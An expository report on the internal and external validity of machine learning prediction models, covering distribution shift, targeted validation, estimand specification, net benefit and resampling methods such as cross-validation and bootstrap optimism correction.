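# Internal and External Validity of Machine Learning Models, and Their Stability When Data Change

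## What internal and external validity mean for a predictive model

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that uses what can be observed about a new case to estimate something not yet known. Hospitals use such models to estimate the chance that a patient has a blood clot, banks to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and photo libraries to sort pictures by what they show. Developers measure a model's performance by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Internal validity is whether that measurement is right for the population that supplied the data, and external validity is whether it also holds for other people, places and times. Researchers in medicine, statistics, education and machine learning all use these terms, but not always with the same meanings.

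### Notation, and two measures of performance

X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for the model, so f(X) is the prediction. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) uses X and Y this way for problems as different as a coin toss, which has no inputs, and image classification, where X is a grid of pixel values and Y is a word such as "cat".

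A medical model makes the notation concrete. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, fitted a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, to 1,295 primary-care patients. Here X consists of eight yes-or-no items and Y is 1 if the patient has a clot and 0 otherwise. The model adds up a score and converts it into a predicted risk:

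predicted risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score starts at −5.02. Being male adds 0.71, the absence of a leg injury 0.67, a difference of at least 3 cm between the calves 1.15, and an abnormal result on a blood test called D-dimer 2.43. A man with all of these and none of the other items scores −0.06, which gives a predicted risk of 48.5%. A woman with no leg injury and none of the other items scores −4.35, which gives a predicted risk of 1.3%.

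A loss function, written ℓ(f(X), Y), puts a cost on a single prediction. With squared error, the man above costs (1 − 0.485)² = 0.27 if he turns out to have a clot. The model's risk is its average loss over a whole population. If P is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the source population, which supplied the development data, and Q the distribution in the target population, where someone intends to use the model, then

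R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E means the average over the population in the subscript. (Doctors also use "risk" for a patient's own chance of an outcome. That quantity is always "predicted risk" here.) Patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model usually has some risk left over. Validity is therefore a separate matter from quality: a correct report that a model predicts badly is perfectly valid.

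Studies of models that predict yes-or-no outcomes commonly report two measures, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases above non-cases. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the condition.

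A model might predict risks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for five patients, of whom those at 0.9 and 0.5 are ill. There are six ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average prediction is 0.46, close to the observed frequency of 0.40. Halving every prediction leaves the ranking and therefore the AUC unchanged, but the average prediction falls to 0.23 while the observed frequency is still 0.40. A model can thus lose its calibration while keeping its discrimination, and many of the failures that researchers find in new populations take this form.

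### Training data, test data and the word "in-sample"

Developers fit several versions of a model to training data, choose the one that performs best on tuning data, and measure its performance on test data used in neither step. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) uses separate data for selection and evaluation because using the same data for both is a source of optimistic bias. For example, if twenty models guess the outcomes of 100 coin tosses at random, the best will typically get about 59 right, even though each model's expected score is 50.

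The word "validation" can be confusing because people in machine learning often call the tuning data the "validation set", whereas a "validation sample" in a medical paper is the group of patients on whom researchers test a finished model.

"In-sample" performance can mean performance on the training data or on held-out data from the same source. A model that stores every training case in a table predicts those cases perfectly but may be useless on the next patient from the same clinic, so good training performance is hardly evidence of anything. Good performance on held-out data is evidence about how the model will perform in the source population. This report therefore uses separate terms, "training performance" and "held-out performance". An "in-distribution" test uses held-out data from the source distribution, P.

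### From experiments to predictions

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, gave the classic definitions of internal and external validity, building on a 1957 article by Campbell. They were writing about causal effects in educational experiments. Suppose a school adopts a new reading textbook and scores rise between September and June. The experiment has internal validity if the textbook caused the rise. But scores might also have risen because the pupils grew older, because they had taken the test before, or perhaps because a different teacher marked the papers in June. Campbell and Stanley listed eight classes of such rival explanations. External validity concerned the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends, and they listed four threats to it. For example, a pretest may make pupils more responsive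 to the textbook, so that the result misleads about pupils who never took a pretest. They considered internal validity the minimum without which nobody can interpret an experiment, and they thought the question of external validity could never be completely answered.

A predictive model involves no treatment, and the claim to be supported is about how well f predicts, so writers who adopted the terms had to decide what to do with their causal part. Some kept it. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, reserves "internal validity" for causal claims and classifies the soundness of a performance estimate as "statistical validity". *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) does much the same for large general-purpose models. If β is the association between a new architecture and a benchmark score, and τ is the architecture's actual effect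 on that score, internal validity means that β = τ. The equality would fail if, say, the laboratories that adopted the architecture had also trained on more data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "external validity" as experimenters do, to refer to the users, tasks and workplaces to which a trial's result extends.

Statisticians also define these terms without reference to causation. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) calls a statement about a quantity θ internally valid if it is correct for the distribution that generated the data. External validity concerns θ under a different distribution that is absent from the data. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) gives similar definitions in terms of unbiased estimates, and allows an estimate to be adjusted to the target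 before it is judged. When θ is a model's risk, these definitions are very close to what clinical researchers mean by the terms.

### Same patients, different patients

Clinical researchers write more often about internal and external validation, which are activities, than about validity. Debray and colleagues credit a 1999 paper by Justice and colleagues, among others, with distinguishing two properties that validation can establish. A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately enough in new samples from the same population, and transportable if it does so in samples from different but related populations. Developers can approximate a test of reproducibility by reusing the development data, for instance with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one part of the data and trains on the rest. Testing transportability requires data from other patients, such as later patients at the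 same hospital, patients in another region, or, more ambitiously, children when the model was developed on adults.

Testing a model on data from elsewhere does not necessarily test its transportability. Debray and colleagues tested their thrombosis model on three outside samples, one of which was so similar to the original that a second model, built to tell the two groups of patients apart, reached an AUC of only 0.56. Good performance on that sample is mainly evidence of reproducibility. "Externally validated" on a product sheet may mean only that the model performed well on a similar sample.

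Each validation study concerns one population. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) defines the target of a conventional validation study as the published model's performance in the validation population. A model therefore has a risk R_Q(f) for each Q rather than external validity in general, and researchers have measured a few of these risks.

### One dataset, many datasets

Machine learning researchers who compare algorithms use the terms in yet another sense. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that criticise evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems. It distinguishes a learning problem, meaning a specific dataset and a metric, from a task, meaning an abstract aim such as "classify images". A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task. Internal validity covers everything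 that can go wrong within a single learning problem, and external validity covers the connection between that problem and the wider task.

Failures of internal validity are often mundane. Two implementations of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm earned average rewards of nearly 2,000 and 500 on the same simulated task. Settings that machine-translation papers often leave out can change the standard BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points, whereas the gap between the two best systems on one dataset was 0.14. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small pictures, had duplicates in the training set, and performance fell by up to 14% in relative terms once researchers removed them. In the comparisons of recommender systems that the review cites, a well-tuned older method beat all the newer ones. Several well-known benchmarks showed little or no sign of the feared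 overfitting after researchers had reused their test sets for a decade, although most of that evidence comes from classification. Because the review drew on papers that went looking for flaws, it is a good catalogue of failures but doesn't show how common they are.

The review lists datasets and metrics that fit the task badly as problems of external validity. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) follow up in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* with cases such as question-answering models that do well on Wikipedia passages but poorly on Reddit posts. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score alone measures, at best, performance relative to one evaluation dataset and one learning problem, and that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions.

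A hospital wants to know whether a fixed model's accuracy transfers to new data, while a researcher with a new algorithm often cares only whether it still beats the old one after both are retrained on other data. The new algorithm can still be better even if both score far lower on that data. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) accordingly proposes a measure of external validity that works on rankings as well as numbers.

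### Right for the wrong reasons

*Generalization of NLP Models* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard for internal validity. In its example, a team trains a model to detect satisfied customers, using 500 customer emails from organisation A and 500 from organisation B. A has the better service, and its emails all contain the words "from org-A", so those words help predict satisfaction. A deep learning model scores over 90% on the test set, and a simpler model that looks for words like "great" and "mediocre" scores 75%. If the deep model has only learned to detect "from org-A", the conclusion that it is better at judging sentiment is wrong even within the experiment, and Elangovan and colleagues say this conclusion lacks internal validity.

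In a real case, researchers trained BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to find statements that one protein modifies another by phosphorylation. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 62.5% on the test set. When experts checked 30 of its confident predictions on a wider set of abstracts, 6 were correct. A simple stand-in model, which used mainly word counts and the distances between words, closely reproduced BioBERT's confident predictions. This supports the suspicion that BioBERT relied on a shortcut. The drop in precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because precision also falls when such statements are rarer, and they may well be rarer in the wider literature.

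In the clinical sense, the email model passes. More mail from the same two organisations would carry the same signature, and the 90% would hold. I find it hard to call that figure invalid, which is a

 reason to keep the accuracy of a figure apart from the explanation for it.

### The meaning from here on

From here on, internal validity means that the measured performance is a sound estimate for the source population, and external validity that the performance or finding holds for populations, places, times or datasets beyond those of development. An advantage of this choice is that both become differences between numbers. Let r be the average loss on the test data. Then

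R_Q(f) − r = [R_P(f) − r] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The left side is the amount by which the model's error in deployment exceeds the reported error. The first bracket is the failure of internal validity, and the second is the failure of external validity. Suppose a team reports an error of 8% because it tuned the model on its test data, but the true error is 11% at its own hospital and 19% at a second hospital. The error at the second hospital is 11 percentage points higher than reported, of which 3 come from the failure of internal validity and 8 from the failure of external validity.

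The bracketed terms can also cancel. If the second hospital has easier patients and the model's error there is 8%, the faulty figure looks confirmed. Elangovan and colleagues insist that internal validity must come first, which is sound advice under these definitions too.

The other meanings are still useful. The causal meaning matters when someone credits a gain to a particular technique, and the benchmark meaning matters when the evidence is a leaderboard. Whether a model predicts for the right reasons matters when it has failed and someone has to find out why.

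### Three ways for data to change

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by splitting the joint distribution in the two ways that probability theory allows:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

Here P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with given inputs, and P(X|Y) the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome.

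**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose a shop predicts umbrella sales from rainfall and opens a branch in a wetter city. Heavy rain is more common there, but for a given amount of rain, people buy as many umbrellas as in the first city.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without it do. If 5% of a clinic's visitors have flu in autumn, the chance that a visitor with a fever has flu is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. If 30% have flu in winter, the chance is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. So P(Y|X) changes too. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*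 that a model therefore cannot in general be well calibrated both before and after a label shift. Its AUC stays the same, because AUC compares a random case with a random non-case and so depends only on P(X|Y).

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), and is called concept drift when it happens over time. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in a bank's loan policy. After such a change, an applicant may be more likely to default than one with the same income and debts a year earlier. A change of definition has the same effect. If the blood-pressure threshold for a diagnosis is lowered, some people will newly qualify for it even though their bodies haven't changed.

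These definitions partly overlap. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* requires P(X) to stay fixed under concept shift, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, requires only that P(Y|X) change. The broader definition is more useful, provided that a change in P(Y|X) that comes entirely from a change in P(Y) counts as label shift. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. González and colleagues mention Twitter's 2017 decision to double the maximum length of a tweet, which altered the inputs of any model that tracked political opinion while the opinions themselves kept changing.

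*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell label shift from covariate shift using data alone. At the flu clinic, 13.5% of visitors have a fever in autumn and 31% do in winter. If this is label shift, 30% of the winter visitors have flu. But local schools may have begun sending every feverish child to the clinic, whatever the cause, so that the chance of flu given a fever is still 30%. That would be covariate shift, and about 10% of the winter visitors would have flu. Without diagnoses, the clinic sees the same 31% in both cases.

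### Why a perfect test on P leaves Q open

Even if a model made no errors on an in-distribution test with unlimited held-out data and perfect labels, so that R_P(f) = 0, we could not conclude anything about R_Q(f) without a further assumption.

Suppose all the source patients are adults, half the target patients are children, and two models agree on every adult but disagree on every child. The models get identical results on every test drawn from P, yet in the target population one may be right every time and the other wrong half the time. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, similarly argues that when scientists use models as measuring instruments, several inequivalent mappings from observations to quantities can satisfy the same standard evaluation. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also shows that the existing measure of a change in P(Y|X)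 is ill-defined when the source and target do not cover the same range of inputs.

Full coverage does not help against concept shift either. If the inputs stay the same but the meaning of the labels is reversed, a model that makes no errors on P is wrong on every case in Q. More generally, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann point out that any statistical finding breaks down if the distribution may shift arbitrarily.

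An assumption about how Q differs from P can limit how large the error on Q could be. If only P(X) changes, and no kind of case is more than ten times as common in the target as in the source, then R_Q(f) can be at most ten times R_P(f). A model with 1% error on P could then have up to 10% error on Q, and a model with zero error on P would also have zero error on Q. Held-out data from P cannot confirm the assumption. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) concludes that no internal validation method can repair an unrepresentative group of patients or a deployment shift absent from the data. A claim about performance on Q therefore needs either data from Q or an argument for what P and Q have in common, and both require first defining Q.

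## Stating what the model must be valid for

Before choosing a test, developers have to write down who will use the model, on whom, and for what purpose, because the same model needs different evidence in different settings. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Targeted validation* with T-MACS, a model that estimates the chance of a heart attack in patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Researchers developed it at a hospital in Manchester and tested it at other hospitals in the city, and a further study covered hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. Doctors in Manchester can rely on the first test and doctors in Auckland should look at the second, but a hospital in London learns little from either.

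Sperrin and colleagues coined the term "targeted validation" for estimating a model's performance in its intended population and setting, though they say the idea was not new. Researchers should identify the target before looking for matching data, and should call a model "valid for" a particular population rather than simply "valid". Some models therefore need no external validation. If a hospital develops a model for its own patients, a test at another hospital adds little, and a careful internal validation may be enough, provided the dataset is large and the researchers correct for overfitting.

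Researchers often have no data from the target setting. Testing the model elsewhere leaves a validation gap, which is the difference between the test setting and the target. Researchers can describe the gap by comparing eligibility criteria and types of patient, or measure it with a model trained to distinguish the two populations, as Debray and colleagues did for thrombosis. They can sometimes narrow it by reweighting the test results to match the target's mix of patients. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients under 70 and 20% of those 70 or older. In a test hospital with equal numbers of each, its error is 15%. If 80% of the target's patients are 70 or older, the reweighted estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. This works only if the error within each age group is the same in both settings. Some gap in time always remains, because models are used after they are tested.

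### How often researchers state their aim

Official guidance has not helped much. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) criticises a recommendation that authors "describe the generalizability of the model" because it does not specify whether the intended use calls for evidence from later patients, other places or other kinds of patient.

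Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched PubMed for papers that developed or validated a clinical prediction model. They found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. The share that mentioned external validation in the title or abstract was 3.0% in 2001 (a single paper), fell to 1.3% in 2007 and reached 13.9% in 2025. They read in full 90 of the 2021 papers that mentioned it. Seventeen discussed external validation only as future work. Of the 73 that attempted it, 50 made clear what kind of transfer they were testing, most often to a different site, and 23 did not.

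The 13.9% could be too low, since searching abstracts for keywords misses validations reported only in the full text, or too high, since 17 of the 90 papers the reviewers checked were false hits. Those 90 papers all come from one year. The reviewers also settled disagreements in the authors' favour, so vagueness may be more common than they found. The search also seems to have missed much of the literature. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate from a random sample that researchers now publish about 10,000 papers a year on new regression-based models alone.

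Other counts are similar, though. Arshi and colleagues found external validation in 14 of 109 development papers from 1995 to 2020 (12.8%). *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found it in 84 of 572 studies of intensive-care models (14.7%), and the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022. External validation is probably uncommon but increasing.

### Six attributes of a claim

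Alpers and Westphal propose a template for stating the claim. They borrow the term "estimand" from clinical trials, where it means the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate. Their estimand for a predictive model has six attributes.

Three of these are static, which means that they are the same in development and in use:

- the prediction task, including the outcome, the inputs and the time period;
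- the model or algorithm, and anything with which researchers will compare it;
- the performance criteria.

The other three may differ between development and use:

- the patient population;
- the clinical context, such as the country, the year, the equipment and the usual treatment;
- the technical requirements, such as a minimum number of training cases or complete inputs.

For each attribute that may differ, researchers write constraints on the development data, on the cases the model will be used on, and on the relation between the two. "At least 100 training patients" is a constraint on development, and "the patient's country is absent from the training data" is a constraint on the relation. Constraints on use cannot refer to the outcome, because nobody knows it when the model makes its prediction. For example, a test of a model for newly admitted stroke patients breaks this rule if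 it leaves out everyone who died on the first day.

Researchers fill in the template twice, once for the intended use (the theoretical estimand) and once for what the available data can test (the empirical estimand). Listing the differences between the two describes the validation gap precisely. Instead of writing "further external validation is needed", researchers can write something like "we have not tested the model outside Italy or on patients admitted after 2020". The framework has no way to measure how much a given difference matters, so a long list of gaps is not necessarily worse than a short one.

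The template also has a place to list events that interfere with predictions. The most common is treatment given after the prediction, which may prevent the predicted outcome. Another occurs when the sickest patients cannot complete a test that supplies one of the inputs, so the model cannot make predictions for the people most likely to die.

### One model, or a new one every year

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records from 1990 to 2000 and never changes it. The newest training data are a year old in 2001 and ten years old in 2010, so a claim that the model is valid in 2001 does not cover 2010. If the hospital instead retrains every year on the previous ten years of records, the lag between training data and use stays constant but the model keeps changing, so the claim must be about the learning algorithm.

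Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the difference as follows. If algorithm A turns a training set D of n cases into the model A(D), the risk of that model is R_P(A(D)), and the risk of the algorithm is its average over all the training sets that might have been drawn:

R_{P,n}(A) = E[R_P(A(D))].

If an algorithm is equally likely to produce models with errors of 8%, 10% and 18%, the algorithm's risk is the average, 12%. The 8% matters to a hospital that has the first model and intends to keep it, while a hospital that retrains every year cares about the 12%, and probably also about how high the error could be in a bad year.

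Alpers and Westphal add the constraints by averaging only over permitted combinations of training set and test case:

E[ℓ(A(D)(X), Y) | the test case and D satisfy the constraints].

For a model intended for new countries, this means that a patient counts only when D contains nobody from the same country.

A claim about an algorithm is much harder to support than a claim about a fixed model, for which a reasonably large set of held-out cases is enough. Luo and Barber prove that if researchers can only run an algorithm and observe the results, and assume nothing about it or the data, they need many times more data than one training set contains. Suppose an algorithm's true average error is 5%, and researchers want an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of confirming this wrongly. The bound implies that they need at least about 50 times as many cases as the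 algorithm trains on. The difficulty disappears if the algorithm produces nearly the same model from any training set, but many algorithms don't. A hospital with twenty years of records can simulate ten rounds of yearly retraining on ten-year windows, but the windows overlap heavily, so the results amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

### Choosing the measure from the decision

Of the 109 papers that Arshi and colleagues examined, 80% reported discrimination and 28% reported calibration. Which measure matters most depends on what people will do with the predictions. If a clinic has time to telephone only the fifty patients most likely to miss an appointment, it needs a good ranking, so discrimination matters most. If a doctor tells patients their chance of surviving an operation so that they can decide for themselves, the probability has to be accurate, so calibration matters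 most. If a predicted risk above some threshold triggers an action, the main question is whether using the model leads to better decisions than doing without it, which net benefit measures.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a trader's profit after currency conversion. The income is true positives, the expenditure is false positives, and the exchange rate comes from the threshold t, the lowest predicted risk at which a decision-maker would act. At exactly that risk, acting and not acting are equally attractive, so t × (benefit of treating a case) = (1 − t) × (harm of treating a non-case). One false positive therefore costs t/(1 − t) as much as one true positive is worth, and for n patients

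net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate the net benefit of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. Choosing a risk threshold of 10% for extensive surgery implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation. At this threshold, the model selected 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign tumours, so its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would give 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.43, and extensive surgery for none would give 0.

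The difference, which looks tiny, can be expressed as a number of avoided operations. Compared with extensive surgery for all, ADNEX spares 296 women the operation and misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine avoided operations, the misses cancel out 180 of the 296, which leaves a gain equivalent to 116 avoided operations, or 13 per 100 women. This gain can't be worked out from the model's AUC of 0.91.

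The threshold should come from the people who make the decision. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds between 5% and 40%, and ADNEX did better than both default strategies across that range. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend reporting discrimination and calibration because these help explain a poor net benefit.

None of these measures shows whether patients fare better once doctors use the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that starts giving radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook but respond better to radiotherapy. Under the new policy they no longer receive it, so they die sooner. The model's AUC stays high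 because it had predicted poor survival for these patients. The claim should therefore specify the treatment decision and the treatment policy under which the predicted risks are meant to hold.

### A complete specification for a stroke model

Alpers and Westphal illustrate their template with the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996 and assigned aspirin and heparin at random. They also used these data to measure how much the choice of estimand changes a model's measured performance. Suppose developers train a model on the five countries with the most patients, for use in a sixth European country. Hospitals there plan to monitor patients more closely if their predicted risk of death is at least 20%. The decision and the tolerances below are invented.

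| Attribute | Intended use | What the five-country data can test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict death within 14 days from 21 items known at the start | The same |
| Model | One fixed random forest (an average of many decision trees), trained on all five countries | Five random forests, each trained on four countries and tested on the fifth |
| Criteria | Net benefit at a 20% threshold, AUC, and observed versus predicted deaths | The same |
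| Population | Everyone with a suspected ischaemic stroke whose symptoms began less than 48 hours ago | Patients of this kind who joined the trial |
| Context | A country absent from the training data, from 2027; doctors choose the treatment | A country absent from the training data, 1991–1996; treatment assigned at random |
| Technical requirements | At least 100 training patients, of whom 5–95% died; no missing inputs in use | The same minimums; typical values fill in missing inputs |

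The developers can use the data to test how well a model works in a country it was not trained on, but only for five countries. They cannot test the effects of thirty years of change in stroke care or of doctors choosing treatments, and the data include nobody who stayed out of the trial. The hospitals would also receive a sixth model, trained on all five countries, which the developers have not tested in a new country.

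The last part of the specification is the tolerated loss in performance. The AUC may be at most 0.03 lower than in held-out patients from the training countries, and observed deaths must be between 80% and 125% of the number predicted. At the 20% threshold, net benefit must exceed that of the better default strategy by at least 0.005, which is equivalent to finding one more patient who would die per 200 assessed, with no more false alarms. Limiting the fall in net benefit between countries would be a poor choice here. The maximum net benefit equals the proportion of patients who die, so it is lower where fewer stroke patients die, even if the model is just as good.

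Developers should also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. If the AUC falls by 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.04, the estimated drop is within the tolerance, but the interval extends beyond it. A cautious rule would be to treat it as unproven that the drop is within the tolerance, and to collect more data.

There is good evidence that researchers are tempted to adjust results to meet a target. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from PubMed abstracts. They found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the usual cut-offs for labels such as "good" and "excellent", and too few just below. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty, so editors' preference for impressive results is unlikely to be the whole explanation.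 Writing down a tolerance beforehand does not stop developers from reanalysing data until a model passes, but if they publish the tolerance with their analysis plan, readers can at least see whether they later changed it.

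## Checking performance on the population the data came from

Developers can test their claim about a model's performance on the source population without collecting new data. Training performance, which clinical researchers call "apparent performance", is usually too good because the model also fits chance patterns in its training cases. The excess is called "optimism". Several methods can remove it, and they differ mainly in how many cases they set aside from training and how often they refit the model.

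### Four procedures

In a **single hold-out**, developers set aside a random part of the data, often 20% or 30%, train on the rest and test once. If nobody has looked at the test set while building the model, the typical gap between measured and true error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test cases (*Rip van Winkle's Razor*, 2021). A measured error of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16% with 100 test cases, and 9.4% to 10.6% with 10,000. A hold-out is the natural choice when data are plentiful or when training takes too much computation to repeat.

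**K-fold cross-validation** suits smaller datasets. Developers divide the data at random into k equal parts, usually five or ten, train a model on all parts but one, and predict the outcomes in the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so every case gets one prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it, and then average the losses. With 500 patients and k = 10, each model trains on 450 patients, and all 500 contribute to the estimate. Developers then train the final model on all 500, slightly more data than the ten test models had, so the estimate tends to slightly understate its performance.

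**Nested cross-validation** is for models with settings to tune. The best of 50 cross-validated scores is usually too high, like the best score of the twenty coin-guessing models in the first section. An outer loop holds out each part of the data in turn, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the rest to choose the settings. The team then refits the model with those settings and tests it on the held-out part. Ten outer parts, five inner parts and 50 candidate settings require 2,510 fits. The chosen settings may differ between outer rounds, so the result describes the whole procedure of tuning and fitting.

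Tuning can also select a setting that does worse on new data than one the search had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) compared tuning scores with scores on outer test sets and found that this did not happen in about 60% of runs. Even in those runs, the winning setting's tuning score can overstate its performance on new data, so teams still need the outer test.

**Bootstrap optimism correction** estimates the optimism and subtracts it. For a model with an apparent AUC of 0.85 it works like this:

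1. Fit the model to all n patients and measure its AUC on the same patients: 0.85.
2. Draw n patients from the data at random, with replacement. Some appear several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all.
3. Repeat every step of model building on this sample, including any selection of predictors. Measure the new model's AUC on the sample, say 0.87, and on the original patients, say 0.82. The difference of 0.05 is one estimate of the optimism.
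4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and average the differences. Suppose the mean is 0.04.
5. Subtract the mean from the apparent AUC: 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81.

With B bootstrap samples, the formula is

corrected AUC = apparent AUC − (1/B) Σ [AUC of model b on sample b − AUC of model b on the original data].

Bootstrap correction is based on the idea that a bootstrap sample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the population. It works well for regression models with a modest number of predictors and requires no test set.

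The bootstrap correction for optimism can fail badly for models flexible enough to memorise their training data. Suppose patients' outcomes are coin tosses, and a model stores the outcome of every patient it is trained on and guesses the rest. Its apparent error is zero. Each bootstrap model is right about the 63% of original patients it has stored and wrong about half of the other 37%, so its error on the original data is about 18%. Its error on its own bootstrap sample is zero, so the estimated optimism is also 18%. Adding this to the apparent error gives a corrected error of 18%, although the true error is 50%. Cross-validation gets this case right because it never tests a model on a patient it has stored. Efron and Tibshirani's "632+" bootstrap of 1997 addresses the problem by giving extra weight to errors on the patients missing from each bootstrap sample.

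### Why clinical researchers discourage splitting

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers that give such guidance. The papers commonly recommend the bootstrap or cross-validation for internal validation and advise against splitting the data, because a split leaves fewer patients both to build the model and to test it.

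When the outcome is rare, splitting the data leaves few cases for training and testing. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome. A 70/30 split leaves 70 of these for training and 30 for testing. With 30 cases and 270 non-cases, a measured AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.90, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent performance. Binuya and colleagues report a rule of thumb that validation studies should have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. A different random split might have given 0.74 or 0.86, and a team that tries several splits can report the most favorable result.

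Machine learning researchers rely on splitting their data into training and test sets. A test set of 50,000 pictures estimates an error rate of 10% to within about 0.3 percentage points, and training a large neural network 500 times for resampling would take too much computation. A fixed test set also lets many teams compare their models on identical cases, and a third party can keep the answers secret.

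Splitting has another advantage, even in medicine, because resampling is reliable only if a computer can repeat every step of model building. If an analyst dropped a predictor after looking at a graph of the full dataset, the bootstrap cannot repeat that decision, and its estimate of the optimism will be too small. Performance on a hold-out set that the analyst never saw reflects the effect of such decisions. The clinical advice to resample is sound for a small dataset and a scripted analysis, but a hold-out set is probably better when the dataset is large and the modelling involves a lot of human judgement.

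### What cross-validation estimates

A team that cross-validates a model usually wants to know that model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that the procedure estimates the algorithm's risk, the average over training sets that Luo and Barber describe, better than it estimates the error of the particular model.

The proof is for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. For given inputs, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so the true error and its estimate are too. If a training set happens to produce a worse model than usual, the cross-validation estimate will not tend to be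 any higher. Cross-validating another dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes would give an equally good estimate of the first model's error.

The same holds for the bootstrap, and for a hold-out if the team later refits the model to all the data. Only a hold-out test without refitting directly measures the final model's performance. This distinction is negligible when cases far outnumber predictors, because all training sets then lead to nearly the same model. The theorem covers only linear regression, though other researchers had already noticed that cross-validation estimates track a particular model's error weakly.

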